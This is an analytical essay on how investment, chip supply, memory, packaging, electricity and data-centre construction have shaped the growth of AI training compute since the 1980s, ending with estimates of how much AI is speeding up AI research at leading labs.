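Thinking Machines, one of DARPA's favourite suppliers, built computers that divided a problem among thousands of processors, but these were hard to program for most kinds of work. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, 90 percent of the company's computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. In 1993, government auditors criticised DARPA for favouring Thinking Machines and Intel, and the official who had championed both lost his job. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. The effects of weak commercial demand and lost government support are hard to separate, but the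 company would have had a better chance of surviving with more private customers.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fear of Japan had helped DARPA get its money. In 1982, the Japanese trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

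ICOT, the institute that ran the project, chose to base the computer on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the rule that every whale is a mammal and the fact that Moby Dick is a whale, the computer can conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. The project's computers would speed up such reasoning by following many chains of deduction at once.

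ICOT succeeded in completing its prototype, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they outperformed the specialised ones, and few customers wanted the new machines. The ministry halved the budget in 1992 and paid for only a small follow-on project. Many of ICOT's researchers went back to the companies that had lent them.

Neither programme is a good test of whether enough compute could produce intelligence. One leading AI chip today performs about 250,000 times as many operations per second as DARPA's planned computer. The two programmes together cost about $1.4 billion over a decade, which, even after adjusting for inflation, is only about two days of the five largest technology companies' spending in 2026. The programmes are better evidence about funding, because both governments stopped paying for machine intelligence when it failed to arrive within about ten years, even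 though some of the research was useful.

### Compute through the AI winters

The history of AI includes several "winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew, but these had surprisingly little effect on how much compute researchers used. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train well-known systems since 1959. That compute roughly doubled every two years until 2012, and the trend changed little during booms and busts.

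Researchers' budgets probably did not need to grow much, because computers kept getting cheaper. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites estimates that the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s. At that rate, a dollar bought about 9 million times as much compute in 2012 as in 1959. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs, doubling every two years, would have grown by a factor of 95 million. Spending on those runs would therefore have had to grow only about elevenfold in 53 years.

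This result is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* finds that training compute doubled about every 20 months before the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At that rate, spending would have grown about 400-fold. That is only 12 percent a year, so cheaper computing was still responsible for most of the growth in training compute.

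Businesses, households and armed forces paid for the earlier growth in computing power by buying computers for their own purposes, so AI researchers could lose much of their funding and still use more compute a few years later. But compute for AI grew only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, far more slowly than it has since 2012.

### Games, cryptocurrency and the cloud

The neural network that started the faster growth was trained on hardware made for video games. Graphics processing units (GPUs) draw three-dimensional scenes by doing similar calculations for many points at once, and training a neural network involves similar arithmetic. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image recognition network that made deep learning famous, in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had cost about $500 at launch, so the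 researchers needed only about $1,000 worth of GPUs.

Researchers alone could not have paid to develop Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia could sell them cheaply because millions of people wanted better-looking games. As late as 2021, according to Lohn and Musser, data centres provided only 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and manufacturers sold most GPUs for personal computers, games or cryptocurrency mining.

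Mining was a much less steady source of demand. Miners earn digital coins by having computers perform enormous numbers of calculations, and for years many used GPUs to mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. They bought more GPUs when coin prices rose and stopped buying when prices fell in 2018. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 24 percent lower than a year before. By 2021, demand for GPUs so exceeded supply that they were selling for two or three times their retail price. The next year, coin prices fell again and Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue, which included many sales to miners, fell by more than half.

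Cryptocurrency miners helped AI researchers by bringing money to the chip industry, but they also competed with them for scarce graphics cards when prices were highest. Some of the miners' experience carried over to AI. CoreWeave, which now rents GPUs to AI developers, began by mining Ethereum.

Cloud computing let AI labs rent chips instead of buying them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft built data centres and rented out computers by the hour to many kinds of customers, spreading the cost of buildings, cooling and staff among them. At 2021 prices, a lab could have rented about 290 of Google's AI processors for a month for $1.6 million. That would have been enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, if the processors had always run at full speed. Lohn and Musser consider $4.6 million a more realistic cost for GPT-3, since processors run below full speed in practice.

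Renting computers let a lab try a large training run before it had the money or customers to justify a data centre. This worked less well as the runs grew. GPT-3 needed a system comparable to one of the world's five largest supercomputers, and few cloud companies had that much spare capacity. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built a supercomputer for it. By then, a cloud company could no longer meet a leading lab's needs with computers it had bought for other customers, so it had to build new ones and count on the lab to pay for them.

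### The faster growth after 2012

AlexNet's success gave researchers and companies a reason to spend more on computing power. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

By 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used equipment worth between $1 million and $10 million, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the $1,000 value of AlexNet's equipment. On a logarithmic scale, larger equipment budgets account for between 55 and 73 percent of the 300,000-fold growth in computing power. The rest came from longer training and from cheaper and more specialised chips. The main cause of growth therefore changed around 2012, from falling computer prices to larger purchases.

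Money alone could not have produced the earlier growth in computing power, because researchers also needed ways to use many chips together. Until about 2014, most trained on no more than eight GPUs because they lacked the software to coordinate more. For the next two years, they could use up to about 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. Human engineers then found ways to divide the work among far more chips. Investors can easily overlook this work because it appears in the record only as growth in compute.

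The trend was already slowing when OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident it would soon stop. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used nearly three years earlier. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* points out that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero was probably an unusually large run for its time, and a trend that ends with such a run looks steeper than it is.

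Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning began, or grown fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues give the same rate for the past decade. Between 2018 and 2026, that rate gives 65,000-fold growth, while OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months gives more than 300-million-fold growth.

Larger budgets account for about 70 percent of the fourfold yearly growth if compute per dollar rose 1.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier. Lohn and Musser cite slower improvement during the 2010s, with compute per dollar doubling every three to five years. At one doubling every four years, the share from larger budgets would be closer to 90 percent. On either estimate, most of the growth since 2012 depended on higher spending.

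### The forecast that money would run out

The 3.4-month doubling led several researchers to ask when the money would run out. Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, Carey (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and Epoch AI credits him with an early argument that it could not last many years. Lohn and Musser made the most detailed forecast. They multiplied the compute the trend implied by Google's rental price of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (a quadrillion operations per second for a day).

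The table compares their projection with the slower trend that Epoch AI found later. The last column starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and uses the same price.

| Date | Cost if compute doubles every 3.4 months | Cost if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | $13 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | $42 million |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | $93 million |
| June 2026 | about $26 trillion, as much as American GDP | $6.7 billion |

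Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend a country's whole GDP on one model, so they concluded that the trend had to break by 2024 or so at the latest. They suspected that it already had. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass American GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later than with constant prices.

AI companies rarely publish what their training runs cost, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. If training compute has doubled every six months since GPT-3, a run in mid-2026 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That run would cost about $800 million at the equipment and building costs of the gigawatt campus described earlier. The 100-day run on the whole campus would cost a little over $2 billion. The largest runs of 2026 therefore probably cost about $1 billion to $2 billion, not counting electricity, staff or failed experiments.

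Even at $2 billion, that is about 12,000 times less than the 3.4-month trend implied. Most of the gap comes from slower growth in compute, since the 100-day run would use about 1,400 times less than the trend had predicted for June 2026. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of eight or nine. This factor is approximate because Google's price included a profit while the campus cost does not, and because Lohn and Musser assumed that chips always run at full speed.

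They were right on the central question, since the trend did break and no one has spent close to $26 trillion on a model. Their estimate for the next large model also holds up fairly well. They expected a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 to cost about $200 million, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected compute growth to slow rather than stop, but they thought future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. They advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI* later repeated that growth was slowing for the largest models and that talent was probably the bigger constraint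 for most researchers. That may have been true of most researchers, but it was a poor guide to the leading companies. Fourfold yearly growth is slower than the old trend, but starting from GPT-3 in 2020, it still gives about 4,000 times as much compute within six years.

Lohn and Musser were also too pessimistic about engineering. They wrote that the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors, and gave the example of a model trained on 4,480 GPUs. By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 GPUs at once. Lohn and Musser also thought that chipmakers had nearly exhausted the gains from less precise arithmetic, but companies have since trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

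The most important thing they missed was probably that products could fund larger models. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to products such as Codex, a program that wrote computer code, and they expected more companies to turn to products instead of training ever-larger models. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, revenue from products helped pay for larger models, and investors, encouraged by that revenue, provided much more money.

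The cost of a single training run was also too narrow a measure of what companies would spend. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, on training one model, and they still seem to be right. But companies now spend three times as much on a single gigawatt campus, because they can use it for many training runs and to serve customers between runs.

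### Who would keep paying

When governments cut AI funding in the late 1980s, chips kept improving because other customers kept buying them. Those customers would provide much less protection now. In the year to January 2025, data centres accounted for almost nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, mostly because of AI. Gaming brought in $11.4 billion, less than the $12.9 billion that Nvidia spent on research and development. If AI companies stopped buying, gamers could not pay for chip development at its present pace.

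Demand for phones, cars and ordinary computers would still support other parts of the chip industry, so progress would not stop. But yearly gains might well fall below the 1.5-fold assumed in earlier estimates of growth after a bust. Compute kept growing through the AI winters partly because demand from AI was too small to affect the chip industry, and it is now large enough to do so.

AI has more sources of money than Strategic Computing had. Several technology companies are competing to build the largest data centres, and the build-out would continue if one of them stopped. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that rising training costs may leave only a few companies able to develop the most advanced models. Those companies also depend on many of the same lenders and shareholders, so a credit crisis could reduce all their budgets at once, much as the 1985 deficit law cut DARPA's projects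 regardless of merit.

The biggest difference is that AI companies have paying customers. The navy's planning system saved its users time, but this gave DARPA no money for faster computers. AI companies' customers pay for such savings, which sustains the economic feedback loop. So if progress towards superintelligence disappointed investors, companies with useful products could keep buying compute, but only as fast as their revenue allowed.

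## Can chips, power and data centres be built fast enough?

A company with enough money can get more computing power almost at once by renting existing chips. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of its larger neighbour. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the deal and reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute but added nothing to the world's supply. Expanding that supply requires making more chips and building the data centres and power supply to run them. If every company orders more before this happens, much of the extra money only raises prices.

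### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI lab would have to wait for new compute at different levels of investment.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
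| Major upgrades to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A lab investing $300 billion in compute might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, made only 1 to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s in 2024. TSMC can upgrade an existing factory in about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines, mainly from the Dutch company ASML. A new factory in the United States takes around three years to build, and permits and other preparation can add more time.

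From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows about 10,000-fold (four tenfold increases) and the wait grows by four to five years. This gives Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait.

Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. If lead times lengthen, it would reach $1 trillion around 2035.

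The delay is so long because it builds up over several rounds of expansion. Suppose the first 2.2-fold expansion takes 12 months. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each round takes about four months longer than the last. The first five rounds then take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months, bringing the company to about $770 billion after more than eight years. It passes $1 trillion in late 2034.

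This result depends heavily on how much lead times lengthen. Epoch AI says they might lengthen by as little as four months for each tenfold increase, in which case the same company would reach $1 trillion in early 2032. The forecast covers all of a lab's compute, so training runs could grow faster for another year or two if the lab moved chips to training from other work.

### One step at a time

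Lead times would matter much less if investors ordered the factories, power plants and data centres at the same time, because the whole build-out would then take only as long as its slowest part.

Epoch AI thinks investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion in one step because nobody knows how much the compute will earn. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus 1 cost nearly $10 billion, so expanding it a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold, release a product, see what it earns, and then decide on the next step.

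Going from $10 billion to $10 trillion takes three tenfold steps. If these steps took four, five and six years, roughly as the rule implies, the expansion would take 15 years, compared with six if everything were ordered at once. But an investor who stopped after the first step would have risked $100 billion instead of $10 trillion.

This half of the argument seems weaker than the half about lead times. Investors can learn about demand from what customers pay for current models, without waiting for a new data centre to open. Epoch AI accepts that better benchmarks or forecasts of economic value might also let them decide sooner. Large technology companies have also committed trillions of dollars without knowing the returns, so one round of investment often starts before the last has finished.

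### What Colossus shows

The best-known counterexample to long lead times is Colossus 1. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it in 122 days with more than 100,000 H100 chips. A project of that size usually takes one to two years.

Its successor, Colossus 2, is taking longer. Epoch AI measures the capacity of large data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It records Colossus 2 growing from no capacity in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents that October and 560,000 in April 2026, and projects 1.1 million for July. On that projection, xAI will have taken about 16 months to build roughly ten times what it first built in four. Both times are much shorter than Epoch AI's estimates for data centres of those sizes.

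Builders can open a large site in stages, so some of Colossus 2 was in use long before the rest was ready. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but a year later it projected that the site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but Epoch AI probably overestimated how long data centres would take to build.

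These examples are much less informative about chip factories. xAI could fill a building in 122 days because the chips already existed. One determined buyer can get chips ahead of others, but the industry as a whole is limited by how many chips the factories make.

### Has growth slowed?

OpenAI has grown faster than Epoch AI's forecast assumed, even before any allowance for lead times. The data centres it uses drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic is growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's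 compute spending has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth in the world's supply of computing power slowed before the forecast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

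Chips have also improved in ways this measure misses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic.

Leading labs have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by using a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total only tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. For the total to quadruple every year instead, the industry would have to more than double its spending every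 year, even with cheaper chips.

The slowdown had not reached the leading labs by late 2026, but most of the chips they were using came from decisions made a year or more earlier. Planned data centres suggest that growth may slow. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest would have about 6.5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Epoch AI projects that the largest site then will be Hyperion, with 3.7 million. That would still be a doubling about every ten months. The projection could also prove too low, because a site built as quickly as Colossus 2 may not have been announced yet.

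### Memory and packaging

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity limits how many finished chips the industry can make.

Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC, which does most of this work, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as many. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) The shortage then eased, which suggests that investment can relieve a packaging shortage within a year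 or two.

Memory has been harder to expand. By the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so they could not get more by outbidding other kinds of buyers. Newer chips also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the older H200. The four companies spent roughly $30 billion more on chip components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of that increase went to memory.

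Epoch AI expects this shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix, one of only three manufacturers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Its chief executive thinks 2027 will be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

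SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this forecast, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Memory shortages have also ended in gluts before, when every manufacturer expanded at once. But customers appear to take the forecast seriously. Some have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines in them.

### Leading-edge wafers

Processors have been easier to get because AI companies could take factory capacity from other customers. In 2025, the four chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, and the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products.

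The share of advanced chip production that AI companies can still take over from other customers is shrinking quickly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025, and would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. If total output stayed constant, AI companies would get almost seven times as many of these wafers in 2026 as in 2025, and one and a half times as many in 2027 as in 2026. After that, taking over the rest would give them only another 11 percent. SemiAnalysis therefore already considered wafers the binding constraint in March 2026, while Epoch AI's data pointed to memory.

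TSMC is building as fast as it ever has. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and expects to double its annual output of 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027. But its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that customers kept raising their orders and he could not tell whether the shortage would get better or worse (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Some of this capacity will arrive sooner than Epoch AI's four to five years. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. The company has brought production at its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, although TSMC may have begun planning earlier.

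Analysts expect TSMC to spend about $75 billion in 2027, only about a fifth more than in 2026. Spending takes time to affect output, but it is hard to see how factory capacity could grow fast enough for new AI chips to add 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. For example, if the supply of wafers for AI and the computing power from each wafer both grew 40 percent a year, the compute added would only about double each year.

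### Electricity and grid connections

A 200-megawatt data-centre campus uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that such a campus also needs its own substations and high-voltage lines. If the 183 gigawatts of American data centres he expects by 2032 ran continuously, they would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now.

The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Connecting one to the grid can take as long, because the grid operator has to study each proposal and may have to add lines. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant opened in 2023 had applied for its connection nearly five years earlier.

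Electricity already limits some companies. In late 2025, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Other companies had power but not enough chips, so the main constraint today may differ between companies. For the industry as a whole, chips look scarcer than power. Memory manufacturers have sold out, while the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

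A company can avoid some of the wait by generating its own electricity, as xAI did at Colossus 1 with gas turbines it brought to the site. On-site generation is often more expensive than grid power, but the $28 billion of computing equipment on a gigawatt campus loses so much value while idle that the extra cost can be worth it. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues still lists energy as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress before 2030.

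### Local opposition

xAI ran some of its turbines before the county had issued an air permit for them, and residents and environmental groups protested about the pollution. Elsewhere, people have objected to the noise of data centres, the water they use and their effect on electricity bills.

Opponents can stop a particular project, but so far they have mostly changed where companies build. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre that needed the city to annex its land. The developer then went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits.

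Companies can also build data centres abroad. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, but Epoch AI projects that an OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2. American limits on exporting advanced chips give the US government some control over how much companies can build abroad.

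Opposition could become a larger problem as the build-out grows, because companies will need many more sites and will already have used the easiest ones. A national backlash over electricity prices would be harder to avoid than a vote in one city.

### Ten and a hundred times today's scale

The table shows what AI would need if it grew ten or a hundred times larger with today's chips. The electricity figures assume that AI now uses about 30 gigawatts, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of "tens of gigawatts".

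| Input | Recent use | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | about 400,000 in 2025 | 4 million, more than the world made for all purposes | 40 million, 12 times world output |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% of 2025 supply | over 9 times 2025 supply | over 90 times 2025 supply |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% of 2025 capacity | over 9 times 2025 capacity | over 90 times 2025 capacity |
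| Electricity | about 30 gigawatts | 300 gigawatts, over 60% of American use | 3,000 gigawatts, about 85% of world use |

Better chips would reduce all of these needs. OpenAI's computing power per watt rose by about a third a year from 2023 to 2025. If efficiency kept improving at that rate while AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, then in two and a half years AI would have ten times as much compute and need about 150 gigawatts. In five years, it would have a hundred times as much and need about 700 gigawatts.

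At ten times today's scale, advanced wafers would probably be the tightest constraint. AI companies would already have taken nearly all the capacity they could from phone makers, and a new TSMC factory might take more than two and a half years to get ready. Memory could still be scarce, but its manufacturers have several years of warning and customers willing to pay for new production lines.

At a hundred times, electricity might well be the hardest to provide. Seven hundred gigawatts is nearly one and a half times what the United States uses on average. Supplying that much is physically possible. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, although most of it was solar and wind, which run well below full capacity on average. But the United States, where most AI compute is, has not built power plants at anything like that rate for decades, and chip production would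 have to expand at the same time.

These limits would more likely delay a hundredfold increase in compute than prevent it. If annual growth fell from 2.5-fold to twofold, the increase would take about six and a half years instead of five. At 1.5-fold, it would take more than 11 years. With twofold growth, spending would have to rise only about sevenfold if each dollar kept buying 1.5 times as much compute every year. That is within the single tenfold increase that investors might be able to finance. But long shortages would probably keep chip prices from falling that fast, and the same increase in compute would then cost considerably more.

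## Can investment be separated from AI improving AI?

People no longer do all the research at the leading AI companies, though the forecasts so far mostly assume that they do. In July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that buys more chips now gets more research done by AI as well as larger training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress comes from the hardware and how much from AI improving AI.

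### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

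Most of the published case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

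Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

Still, the finding fits the faster growth in time horizons that METR has measured. The evaluators also don't seem to have been looking for a speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

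### Dividing the credit

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Physical compute accounts for 55 percent of the growth in effective compute. If that contribution stayed the same and better algorithms caused the doubling, algorithms must have improved 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner,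 so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report about 12 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers who produce more ideas give their company a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

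Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute. Software then improves four times as fast. The AI gain alone would make it improve 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times, so removing either one would lose more than half of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up and compute for 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

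No formula can fully separate investment from AI improving AI, because the company might not have bought the chips if AI had not made them so useful. In this example, 1.9 times is the relevant figure for the investment question only if investors would still have paid for the chips without that added usefulness.

### What an AI researcher is worth in chips

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the quality of AI research in units of compute, which makes it easier to compare with investment. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and training language models. Each tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

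Twenty-four human experts, many from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

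On problems like these, a company without AI researchers would need about 2.3 times as much compute to keep up. At the past decade's growth rate, physical compute increases that much in about seven and a half months. But more chips would not perfectly replace AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn ran experiments one after another, and running many at once gives researchers fewer chances to learn from each result.

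Since December 2025, the models' efficiency advantage over the experts has doubled about every three months. If that continued for another year, Opus 5.5's successors would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts, and no company could buy enough chips to make up the difference. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models seem to be getting faster at reaching good results much more quickly than they are improving the results.

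The models also rely on existing ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of their submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result may partly reflect the problems and the short time allowed. When the team hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

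Much of research is deciding which problem to work on, and TasteVal does not test this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for random choice.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

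AI could double the pace of research and still depend on growing investment. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without growth in outside inputs, by following the effects of one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

1. The extra point makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same percentage, because algorithms and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year.
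3. Each 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

If a one-point gain in an AI's score makes research about 15 percent more productive, the added productivity produces about one more point, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1. Above this threshold, each round adds more than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

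The best estimate so far is that engineers become 9 percent more productive with each point that a model's score rises. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9 percent a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit. Labour is also only one part of research, so with the formula that Tadepalli uses, fourfold labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent a point.

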